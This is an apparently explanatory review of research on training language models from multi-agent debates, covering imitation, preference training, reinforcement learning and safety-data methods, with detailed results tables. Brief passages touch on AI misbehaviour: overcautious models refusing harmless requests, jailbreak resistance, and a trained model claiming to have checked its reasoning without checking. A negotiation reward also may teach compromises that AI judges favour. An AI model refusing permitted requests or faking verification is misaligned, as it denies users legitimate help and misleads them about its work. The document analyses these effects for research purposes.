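*Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes training a single model on both its first answers and the answers it gives after reading a debate. The abstract reports gains both in debates and when the model works alone. These gains show what training for debate can do for a single model, but they provide little evidence about the effect of imitation because the method uses reinforcement learning.

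### Does the structure of the exchange matter?

Training a generator on selected responses leaves out who replied to whom. In *MAGDi*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) tried to keep that information. They used ReConcile debates among GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 to train open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so this was distillation from stronger teachers. Training also relied on an answer key.

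The researchers represented each discussion as a graph. Each response is a node, labelled right or wrong, and an arrow runs from it to every later response by a teacher that had read it. If the three teachers agree immediately, the graph has three nodes and no arrows. After one round of discussion, it has six nodes and nine arrows. The researchers built 1,000 graphs for each of five tests. Graphs without arrows were the most common, so many questions provided no discussion to learn from.

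Training combined three losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small:

*L* = *αL*₊ + *βL*₋ + *γL*ᵢ

*L*₊ is the ordinary imitation loss on right responses. *L*₋ compares right responses with wrong ones. The student gives each response a score between −1 and 1, and the loss for a pair is max(0, 1 − *s*₊ + *s*₋). For example, a right response with a score of 0.7 and a wrong one with 0.2 give a loss of 0.5. The loss is zero only when the right response scores at least one point higher than the wrong one.

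To compute *L*ᵢ, a small extra network combines the student's internal representation of each response with those of the responses linked to it by arrows, then predicts which responses are right. Training to reduce errors in this prediction also changes the student. The researchers remove the extra network after training, and the student answers by itself, given only the question.

Chen and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table gives Mistral-7B's average accuracy on the five tests.

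| Training material | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Right responses from GPT-4 only | 52.3 |
| Right first-round responses from all three teachers | 53.8 |
| Right responses from all rounds | 54.8 |
| The same, plus comparison with wrong responses | 55.5 |
| The same, plus the links between responses | 56.9 |

Copying GPT-4 accounts for 6.1 points of the total gain of 10.7. Adding the responses that the teachers wrote after reading one another's answers improves on first-round responses alone by 1.0 point. Some of that may come from having more text to train on, since Chen and colleagues didn't compare these later responses with an equal number of extra independent ones. Adding the links brings another 1.4 points.

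In *Overtaught, Underlearned* (October 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained new students on four of the five sets of graphs and found that MAGDi had a smaller lead over plain imitation. Plain imitation of every right response raised a newer version of Mistral-7B from 50.9% to 68.7%, and the full MAGDi method raised it to 69.8%. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGDi's lead was 0.7 points. In Chen and colleagues' original results, its lead on the same four tests was about two points.

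Zhou and colleagues also tested students on three sets of questions outside the training tasks. MAGDi scored 0.5 points below plain imitation with one model and 0.3 points below with the other. Nearly all the benefit of these discussions seems to come from the correct solutions, which a developer can use without recording who replied to whom.

After plain imitation, the student model, Mistral, still got 14.9% of the training questions wrong, even though the examples included at least one correct solution to each. About 39% of the correct solutions were near-repetitions of others, based on the similarity of their wording as measured with the untrained model.

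Their own method, FAR, therefore trains the student in two stages. The researchers first train it on a smaller set of representative solutions. The student then attempts the training questions alone, and the researchers use its mistakes to choose questions for further training. They also choose some questions that it answered correctly but whose stored solutions differ a lot from the one it was trained on. For each chosen question, the student receives a correct solution from the discussion and writes a new explanation, which becomes a training example if it passes a set of checks.

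This raised Mistral from 69.4% after the first stage to 74.3%. Training again on the teachers' original solutions gave only 69.9%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting. A model may learn more easily from explanations in its own style. If so, debates among copies of the student would have an advantage, because they produce such text from the start. But FAR depends on an answer key to find the student's mistakes and to check the new explanations.

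MAGDi offers some evidence that varied training material keeps a student's answers varied. On GSM8K, voting among ten answers raised accuracy by 4.4 points for the untrained Mistral, 11.2 for a student of GPT-4 and 15.2 for the MAGDi student, which reached 67.4%. The three teachers in the discussion were different models, so these results give little reason to expect the same effect from three copies of one small model.

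### Can one model learn to debate in its head?

AgentArk aims to train a single model to work through the steps of a debate in one response, such as proposing a solution, looking for mistakes and revising it, rather than only copy good answers. Researchers call this internalising the debate. Five copies of a teacher model debate for up to three rounds, and Luo and colleagues keep only reasoning that leads to the correct answer. They especially value cases where an agent started out wrong and recovered.

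Most of the experiments use a teacher larger than the student, and the paper's reported average gain of 4.8% comes from these cases. In one set of tests, which is closer to self-improvement, Qwen3-8B learns from debates among copies of itself. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K questions.

| Training for Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.2 |
| Final answers from the answer key, without reasoning | 81.4 |
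| Imitating reasoning from its own debates | 87.1 |
| Imitating several different solutions per question | 86.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a step-by-step scorer | 88.4 |

Neither form of imitation helped. The apparent losses may be due to chance, because with 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Label errors can't explain the lack of improvement, since the researchers had removed every wrong answer. Qwen3-8B already solved most of these problems and apparently had little to learn from copying its own debates.

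The step-by-step scorer is a separate model trained on examples from the debates to rate individual steps of reasoning. The student then writes its own solutions and learns to produce the ones that get higher ratings. When Qwen3-8B was its own teacher, this training did not improve it beyond the margin of error. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student reached 89.1%, compared with 86.7% from imitation. Reaching 89.1% took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, compared with six hours on one for imitation.

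Imitation can make a student look more careful without making it more accurate. Luo and colleagues used another language model to rate students' reasoning, and the average rating for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 3.48 after imitation. But when Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest student, imitated the 32-billion-parameter model's debates about GSM8K, its accuracy on that test fell from 41.9% to 39.0%. In one printed example, a trained model correctly counts 27 eggs, then imitates a reviewer by repeating the whole solution and saying its reasoning is correct, without checking anything.

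AgentArk also compares a student trained on debates with one trained on independent samples chosen by majority vote, which *Multiagent Finetuning* does not do. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, the student was Qwen3-8B, and the student answered alone in both cases. The student scored between 88% and 89% on GSM8K after imitating solutions from the vote, whether it trained on one solution per question or several. Its scores after imitating solutions from debates were 86.7% and 87.1%.

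## Does it help to learn from the rejected answers too?

Training on a debate's rejected answers as well as its winning ones usually works better than copying the winners alone. Two studies compare these approaches directly. In both, copying the winners barely changed a model's average accuracy when it answered alone, while methods that also used minority or wrong answers raised it by 4 to 14 points without an answer key. However, the study with the largest gains cut off every response after 256 tokens, so its models partly learned to finish within that limit.

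### From one debate to a pair of answers

In the muffin debate, agents A and B finished at $207 and agent C at $225. Imitation training would use the last responses of A and B and discard C's. Preference training keeps C's response as an example of what not to write. This gives two training pairs, one with A's response preferred to C's and one with B's preferred to C's.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* introduces MACA (Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment), a system that builds such pairs. One of the training methods it uses is DPO, or direct preference optimisation. For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

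*L* = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The constant β, usually 0.1 in MACA, controls how far the model can move from the original.

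For the pair in which B's $207 beats C's $225, both fractions equal 1 before training, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes B's response twice as likely and C's a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes ln 2 − ln 0.25 = 2.08, and the loss falls to 0.59.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this training adjusts every step of both solutions. It makes the step where C ignores the burnt muffins less likely, along with harmless phrases that happen to appear only in C's response. Those accidental differences should mostly cancel out over many pairs.

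The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so it can fall either because the preferred one becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. In MACA's training curves, the likelihood of the preferred responses changed little while the rejected ones became much less likely, so the models mainly learned to avoid the rejected responses.

DPO can't use a question when all the agents agree, because there is no answer to reject. MACA therefore also tests KTO, a related method that treats each response as good or bad without pairing it with another. KTO could use all three responses to the muffin problem, as well as the responses from a unanimous debate.

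These labels come from the majority, so some pairs mark the correct solution as rejected. In one printed debate, a car used 4 gallons of petrol over 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly works out a range of 300 miles, but the consensus is 48. A pair from this debate would train the model to prefer the wrong solution.

Such pairs do limited damage if most of the others are right. In MACA's sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses. The researchers also tried ranking responses by the model's own token probabilities. This separated right from wrong less well, with 51.5% of higher-ranked responses correct and 33.2% of lower-ranked ones, and gave usable pairs for only half as many problems.

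### Rewarding new attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that can work from just the consensus answer of a debate. The student writes several new attempts at the question. In MACA's version, an attempt scores 1 if it ends in the consensus answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the program then subtracts the group's average from each score.

Suppose a student makes four attempts at the muffin problem and gets $207 three times and $225 once. Each $207 answer earns a reward of 1 and the $225 answer earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, so each $207 attempt scores +0.25 and the $225 attempt scores −0.75. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all four attempts give $207, every score is zero and the question has no effect on training.

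The student's own mistakes replace the debate's rejected answers. This keeps the training relevant as the student improves, but the student has to keep generating new attempts. When the researchers trained on majority votes, GRPO took between 2.2 and 7.7 GPU-hours, while DPO took less than 0.6.

### Imitation and preference training compared

The MACA experiments used four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated 1,500 training problems for two rounds, and the researchers tested the trained model on 500 others. They did this separately for GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice set MathQA. The table gives the percentage of problems that one model answered correctly on its own, averaged over three training runs.

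| Model and test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Average, all models and tests | 32.7 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

DPO raised the average score by almost 14 points, while imitation did not raise it. The main exception was Phi-4B, which gained nothing from DPO on MATH or MathQA, although GRPO raised its scores on them by 2.8 and 10.7 points, respectively.

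The most striking case is Llama-8B on GSM8K, which lost 16 points through imitation and gained 19 through DPO. Imitating only correct responses lowered the score to 40.2%, so wrong labels can't explain the loss. Llama-8B also got worse at debating, whether or not the training prompts included the other agents' answers, so the lack of those answers when the model works alone doesn't fully explain the loss either.

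DPO also let a single Llama-8B outscore a debate among untrained copies, which reached 74.0% on GSM8K. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, by contrast, a single student usually scored below the untrained debate. Trained copies of Llama-8B still scored higher when they debated, at 81.9%, but debate added 4.5 points after training, compared with 16 before. Two further cycles of debate and training raised the single model's score by a little under two points in total.

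### How much came from finishing in time?

To save memory and computation, the researchers stored each parameter in 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, and limited responses to 256 tokens. Many untrained models couldn't finish their solutions within that limit, which cut off 82.8% of Qwen-2B's responses on MATH.

Some starting scores are below random guessing. Untrained Qwen-2B scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options gives 20%. It often ran out of space or failed to put its answer in the required format. On MathQA, which also has five options, KTO raised its score from 5.0% to 22.2%. The final score is about what guessing would achieve, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at math.

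Preference training is well suited to teaching a model to finish its answer before it runs out of space. An unfinished response has no final answer to match the majority's, so it is rejected, and the model learns to avoid responses like it. Imitation trains the model only on accepted responses, which include no unfinished ones.

The researchers retested two models with a limit of 512 tokens. Both models had received preference training on all three sets of problems, with the original 256-token limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

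| Model and test | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Trained, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |

The short limit lowered the baselines. With a longer limit, Llama-3B's gain on GSM8K disappears and its gain on MATH falls from 21 points to 6. Qwen-2B keeps much more of its gains.

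The researchers also ran three comparisons without quantisation and with a 2,048-token limit, which no response reached. Training raised Qwen-2B from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH, and Llama-3B from 45.1% to 60.9% on MathQA. The trained models' responses were also 22% to 36% shorter. These are real improvements, although Qwen-2B's gain on MATH was less than half its gain under the usual restrictions. Quantisation had lowered that model's starting score on MATH by about nine points, but it made little difference in the other two comparisons.

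The researchers estimate that at least 69% of the gains came from better reasoning rather than from finishing more responses. They estimate that finishing more responses contributed nothing for Qwen-2B on MATH, but their other results contradict this, since a limit of 512 tokens tripled the same model's score without any training.

None of these extra tests included Llama-8B, which had the most impressive results. MACA's version rose from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K after DPO, but in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model of the same size scored 81.7% without fine-tuning. MACA's gain may therefore largely be a recovery of accuracy lost to the restrictions.

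### Would a vote have done as well?

Two other methods, both from 2025, learn from majority votes without debate. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses GRPO to reward a model for matching the majority of its own independent answers. ScPO (self-consistency preference optimisation) uses DPO to train a model to prefer responses that agree with the majority. The MACA paper describes both as single-round special cases of MACA.

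They tested close versions of TTRL and ScPO, using votes on the agents' first answers as labels. The ScPO version left out a term that gives some pairs more weight. Four models, each answering alone, gained an average of 3.8 points on MATH and GSM8K from the TTRL version, 5.7 from the ScPO version and 13.3 from DPO on debated answers.

Comparing the two DPO versions is especially useful because they use the same kind of training. The debate version scored higher in all eight combinations of model and test. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-8B started at 67.8% and reached 80.7% with the vote and 86.0% with the debate. Its starting score was ten points higher than in the main experiment. The TTRL version was erratic, with a gain of 24.5 points for Qwen-2B on GSM8K and a loss of 22.3 for Llama-3B.

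This is the best evidence so far that debate produces better training data than voting, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The vote used three answers per question, while the debate produced six. The debate version also used more computation overall, 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours compared with at most 0.58 for the ScPO version. A vote among six or more answers might have narrowed the gap.

It's also unclear why the debated answers worked better. For the Llama and Phi models, the average agent usually became less accurate after reading the others' answers, and when it improved, it gained at most 1.3 points. The second-round responses may have been better examples for another reason, such as being more complete or more concise.

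Seeing the other agents' answers during training wasn't the reason either. When the researchers removed those answers from the training prompts, a model working alone did just as well, averaging 51.9% without them and 51.5% with them. Keeping them helped mainly when the trained models debated, and then by only about one point.

Correct labels were no better than debated ones, which is perhaps the strangest result. The researchers repeated the DPO training using an answer key to decide which responses to prefer. On MATH and GSM8K, the four models answering alone averaged 49.1% with correct labels and 51.5% with debated ones. When two models were trained on all three sets of problems at once, the two kinds of label usually gave results within a point of each other.

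Debated labels can't be more accurate than the answer key. As with Gemma-7B in *AgentArk*, these models may have mostly learned how to set out a solution, which doesn't require correct labels. Training with correct labels was also sometimes unstable. With KTO, it lowered Llama-3B's GSM8K score from 57.3% to 27.3%, while training with debated labels raised the score to 66.3%.

### Debate, Train, Evolve

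Srivastava and colleagues used GRPO as their main method and allowed much longer responses. They first changed the debate prompt, because agents often dropped a right answer for a confident wrong one or favoured the longer explanation. In their Reflect-Critique-Refine procedure, each agent must look for mistakes in its own reasoning, criticise two other solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new reasoning step.

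The prompt they print for maths problems is looser than this. It tells the agent to "identify any errors in reasoning" and then either defend its answer, correct it, or explain why another agent is right. Even so, it cut the rate at which agents copied wrong answers on GSM-Plus, a harder extension of GSM8K, from 28% to 13%. Compared with Du and colleagues' original prompt, it raised debate accuracy by an average of 3.7 points on GSM-Plus and 1.9 on GSM8K.

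After the debates, the student practises on the same questions and earns a reward for each attempt:

reward = 2 × (matches the consensus) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × *e*^(−length/120)

Length is measured in tokens. A well-formatted attempt of 120 tokens scores 2.68 if it matches the consensus and 0.68 if it doesn't. An attempt that doesn't match can't score more than 1, so a student can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief.

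The system also extracts a summary of the reasoning from each debate, but the reward depends only on the consensus answer, so the student never copies the agents' arguments. With this reward, the debate can help only by supplying better labels, and a majority vote that was right equally often should work about as well.

The table shows the results after one cycle, in per cent.

| Model | GSM-Plus, untrained | GSM-Plus, debate | GSM-Plus, student alone | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, student alone |
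|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 81.7 | 86.8 |

On GSM-Plus, the students gained 8.92 points on average and did better alone than the untrained models did in a debate. The average gain on GSM8K was about three points. The main comparisons don't include a student trained on majority votes, so they show that the whole procedure works but not that the debate was necessary.

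The GSM-Plus training and test problems may also overlap. The training pool has 10,552 problems, exactly eight times the number of test questions in GSM8K, which suggests that it contains eight variations of each. The dataset description doesn't mention a check for overlap between this pool and the 2,400 test problems. If they do overlap, the student models trained on some of their test questions, though without seeing the correct answers.

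Qwen-7B lost 2.35 points on GSM8K, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to debates that overemphasised shortcuts. The reward may have contributed too. GRPO here divides each score by the spread of rewards within the group, so when every attempt matches the consensus, even small differences in length have a large effect. Qwen-7B already solved about 90% of these problems, so much of its training may have pushed it towards shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

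As in the MACA study, imitation did poorly. On GSM-Plus, the three smaller Qwen models averaged 57.5% before training, 57.8% after imitation, 61.8% after DPO and 66.7% after GRPO. So the advantage of learning from rejected answers doesn't depend on MACA's tight limit. But GRPO did better than DPO here and worse in most of MACA's tests, so neither is clearly better. The GRPO students also wrote new attempts throughout training and had explicit rewards for format and length.

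Questions that needed no debate were still useful for training. The three Qwen students averaged 62.3% on GSM-Plus when trained only on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, and 66.7% when the training set also included questions where the agents had agreed from the start. The full set was larger, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but a developer who runs debates only on the disputed questions should still keep the others for training.

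### A second cycle, and forgetting

Another cycle of debate and training helped little and often lowered scores. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for Qwen-3B on GSM8K, while Qwen-1.5B lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus. Compared with the first cycle, scores fell by an average of 0.9 points for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 1.6 points for smaller ones.

Researchers call this forgetting, because new training overwrites an ability the model already had. Srivastava and colleagues linked it to how far the student's probabilities moved between cycles, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. For Qwen-1.5B, the divergence was 0.37 with the most random sampling setting and 0.19 with a much less random one. The less random setting also prevented most of the forgetting, so they reduced the randomness after the first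 cycle for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Small models also lost some ability in other subjects. After one cycle on GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B did 2.2 points worse on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 points worse on easy science questions. But Llama-8B gained 6.7 points on harder science questions after training only on arithmetic word problems. It can't have learned the science from those problems, so better-organised answers are again the likely cause.

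### Methods that need correct answers

Three related methods use an answer key: *ACC-Debate*, MADA-RL and Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Self-Debate*). The table compares them with the methods above.

| Method | Correct answers used? | Source of the training signal | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACA | No | Majority after a debate | DPO, KTO or GRPO |
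| Debate, Train, Evolve | No | Consensus after a debate, format and length | GRPO |
| TTRL | No | Majority vote without debate | GRPO |
| ScPO | No | Majority vote without debate | DPO |
| ACC-Debate | Yes | Whether a message makes the right final answer more likely | DPO |
| MADA-RL | Yes | Correctness, length and improvement on first answers | GRPO |
| Self-Debate RL | Yes | Correctness before and after reading two attempts | A variant of GRPO |

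ACC-Debate pairs an ordinary message with one steered towards or away from the correct answer, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer whichever message leads to that answer more often. The researchers train the critic first, then train the actor to make good use of the critic. They found that one pass of this was enough. The trained actor and critic have to debate whenever someone uses the system.

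MADA-RL gives its critics credit for correcting others. Pulici and colleagues give a critic 2 points for a correct answer, adjust slightly for length, and subtract twice the share of generators that were right. If one generator in three was right, a correct critic scores about 1.33. If all three were right, a critic scores about zero for agreeing and about −2 for changing to a wrong answer.

The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model in the same role. Removing the subtraction lowered the team's accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

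Self-Debate RL has a model read its own wrong attempts before it answers again. The model first attempts a question eight times, earning +1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each incorrect one. The program picks one attempt with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shows them to the model in random order. If the most common answer always came first, the model could learn to choose the first one, since the most common answer is usually the better one. The model then writes four or eight new answers, which earn rewards in the same way.

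On the muffin problem, the model might read one solution that gives $207 and another that gives $225. It earns the reward only if it works out which is right, so it practises the independent judgement missing from the martingale model of debate.

Liu and colleagues compared self-debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, also with an answer key. Averaged over four maths tests, Qwen3-8B answering alone scored 52.7% after ordinary training and 56.3% after self-debate training. The gains for two smaller models were 1.3 and 1.5 points. In a debate among five copies, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 53.6% to 61.6%, again a larger benefit than when it answered alone. Self-debate training also produced up to twice as many responses per question, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

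## Does debate data help where answers cannot be checked?

Debate data probably does help where answers cannot be checked, but by less than the headline results suggest. In two experiments from 2024, student models learned more from text that models had debated than from text written without debate. In a 2025 comparison on safety, debate mainly reduced needless refusals. All three studies used debaters more capable than the student, and other models did most of the scoring.

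### Why a vote no longer works

A vote works for the muffin problem but not for a letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit, because no two agents will write the same letter. Agents can vote on a contested question, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory, but the result is only their most common opinion, and a student trained on it would learn to present one side as the answer.

Safety judgements depend on a policy as well as facts. "How to kill a Python program?" is harmless, but an overcautious model may refuse to answer it because of the word "kill", and three copies of that model would probably all refuse.

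The training set then has to be built by some method other than counting answers. An editor can rewrite an answer, a summariser can merge several, or a model judge can choose between them. If the model used for this has a bias, such as favouring long answers, the bias affects every example in the same direction.

Much of the research avoids the problem. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025), which combines debate with preference training, tests only knowledge and reasoning tasks.

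### Rewriting answers

*CoEvol*, from 2024, tries to improve an existing answer. Two debaters discuss whether the answer responds accurately to the instruction. In the first round, one has to defend the answer and the other to criticise it. In the second, each assesses the other's review and is free to take any position. An advisor turns the discussion into at most three suggestions, and an editor rewrites the answer.

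A judge then compares the old and new answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. If the new answer wins, it replaces the old one and the cycle starts again, up to three times. If they tie, the old answer stays. Each cycle takes eight model calls.

In one example, the instruction is to name the three primary colours, and the original answer is red, blue and yellow. The edited answer adds that red and blue make purple and that blue and yellow make green. The judge prefers the edited answer, partly for information about "art and design" that the answer, as printed, doesn't contain.

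The researchers took 9,000 random examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and had ChatGPT play every role. They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the rewritten answers. GPT-4 scored the students on MT-Bench, which rates short conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the student's answer to a reference model's.

| Training answers | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
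|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.28 | 8.31 |
| New answer from ChatGPT | 4.05 | 26.15 |
| Advice, then an edit | 4.09 | 30.17 |
| Debate, advice, then an edit | 4.17 | 38.25 |
| Full method, with a judge and up to three cycles | 4.32 | 43.55 |

Adding the debate raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.1 points but the MT-Bench score by only 0.08. About half of the full method's gain on AlpacaEval came from having ChatGPT write a new answer, which is distillation from a stronger model. The debate also added four calls per cycle, and the researchers didn't test whether four more calls to the advisor would have worked as well.

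The method also improved data that was already good. Mistral-7B scored 80.1% on AlpacaEval after training on 6,000 conversations selected for quality. It scored 83.5% when ChatGPT rewrote the answers and 89.8% when Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, rewrote them. These runs didn't test the debate separately from the other steps.

### Contested questions

A developer may want a model that can argue whichever side of a contested question the user chooses. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how existing models fail at this. When a user asked Vicuna-7B for a case against mandatory organ donation that took account of religious concerns, it argued that donation was good.

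DEBATunE has two copies of ChatGPT argue opposite sides of a topic. They don't try to agree, and no judge picks a winner. One copy writes a statement for its side, the other attacks it, and the first replies and revises. After two rounds, the first copy writes a final statement, which becomes the student model's training answer. The training set covers 630 topics, with statements on both sides of each.

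The control group trained on statements that ChatGPT had written about the same topics without debate. GPT-4 estimated how much of each student's statement favoured each side, and was not told which side the student had been asked to support. The table gives the percentage of statements that kept to the assigned side.

| Training statements | Arguing for | Arguing against | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
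| No debate | 94.6 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| One round | 95.4 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Two rounds | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Three rounds | 96.7 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The test had 480 statements, so two rounds of debate produced about 43 more successes than no debate, and about 40 of those argued against the proposition. This is better evidence for debate than CoEvol's because the topics and the writer stayed the same and the effect was large. But ChatGPT made more calls for each debated statement, and having it revise its own work might have closed some of the gap.

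Keeping to one side is also a narrow goal. Alpaca-7B, an older model, scored 91.0% on the same measure because it mostly repeated the argument the user had given it. When GPT-4 separately compared overall quality on 160 questions, the student trained without debate beat Vicuna on 118, and the student trained on two-round debates beat it on 135.

People also checked 100 statements from each of two models, and judged 11 from the final DEBATunE model and 53 from Vicuna to be failures. Each sample included every statement that GPT-4 had marked as a failure, so these counts don't estimate the models' overall failure rates. The check supports GPT-4's scoring, but it didn't include the student trained without debate. Li and colleagues note that they didn't try weaker models as debaters.

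*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to resolve conflicts instead of arguing one side. Qwen3-14B negotiates with a frozen copy of itself over 1,100 dilemmas written by Gemini 3 Pro. In one, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist. Each copy receives one of two opposing priorities, such as keeping costs down and raising quality.

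GPT-4o-mini decides whether the two agents have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, it scores the final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they don't agree within seven turns, the reward is zero. Reinforcement learning then makes negotiations that earn higher rewards more likely.

This reward favours almost any agreement over an unresolved disagreement, even when there are good reasons to disagree. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model was much better at resolving conflicts than a version trained without negotiation, and about equal on collective agency. The conflict tests closely resembled its training, and no people rated the answers, so the model may have learned to produce the kind of compromise that AI judges rate highly.

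### Bias and safety

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLDF, a method that uses debates to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. For age bias, a language model plays three people aged 20, 40 and 60 who discuss topics such as gardening. After each of five rounds, the model acts as a referee and scores every statement for bias from 0 to 10. Scores above 3 count as high bias.

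The student first trains on the low-bias statements. The reward model learns from pairs, with the loss

*L* = −ln σ( *R*(low-bias statement) − *R*(high-bias statement) )

where *R* is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. If the low-bias statement scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The student then practises writing answers that earn a high reward. The referee's scores therefore determine what the student learns to treat as biased.

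In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 generated the debates, and the student models had 6 to 7 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that does have correct answers, the four students averaged 41.2% before training and 62.1% after RLDF. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 60.7%, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback without debate reached 58.3%. So debate may have added a few points, but training without it produced most of the improvement.

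In another version, each student debated with itself, which is closer to learning from weaker models. Those results are hard to trust because all five bias scores for one student, ChatGLM3, and their margins of error are identical to those reported for prompting it to think step by step. The scores for another student, Baichuan2, are identical to those for AI feedback without debate.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDSAFE, an Amazon system that writes safety training data directly through discussion between agents, with Mixtral 8x22B in every role. One agent identifies the harmless and harmful intentions behind a request and drafts reasoning and a reply. Two agents then take turns correcting the draft against five written safety policies until they agree or run out of turns. A refiner removes repetitive or deceptive reasoning and anything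 that breaks the policies.

The researchers generated 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, and trained two 7-billion-parameter student models on 9,000 of the 10,000. They trained the control students on existing safe answers without written reasoning. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Student and test | Before training | Existing safe answers | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
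| Mistral, safe replies to real users' unsafe prompts | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral, safe replies to jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral, harmless questions answered | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Mistral, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, safe replies to real users' unsafe prompts | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, safe replies to jailbreaks | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, harmless questions answered | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
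| Qwen-2.5, exam questions (MMLU) | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. AIDSAFE made both students much more resistant to jailbreaks, but Qwen lost 15 points on exam questions.

The table compares training with written reasoning to training without it, so it doesn't show what the discussion added. To measure that, Kumarage and colleagues trained other students on reasoning that a single Mixtral model had written without discussion. Those students were about as safe, but they refused more harmless questions. That difference may come from the refiner rather than the discussion, since the researchers designed the refiner partly to remove repetition that could cause needless refusals.

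Preference pairs were harder to make. The researchers took several answers from the trained student and ranked them with a safety classifier, but the best and worst followed the policies almost equally well. They had to create the rejected answers deliberately, by adding misleading beliefs to the prompt. On a maths problem, they could have used an answer with the wrong total.

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to having small models improve themselves. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini answer harmful requests, read one another's answers and revise their own. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard, marks each response as safe or unsafe. When a response is marked unsafe, GPT-4o-mini writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the small models are fine-tuned on these lessons.

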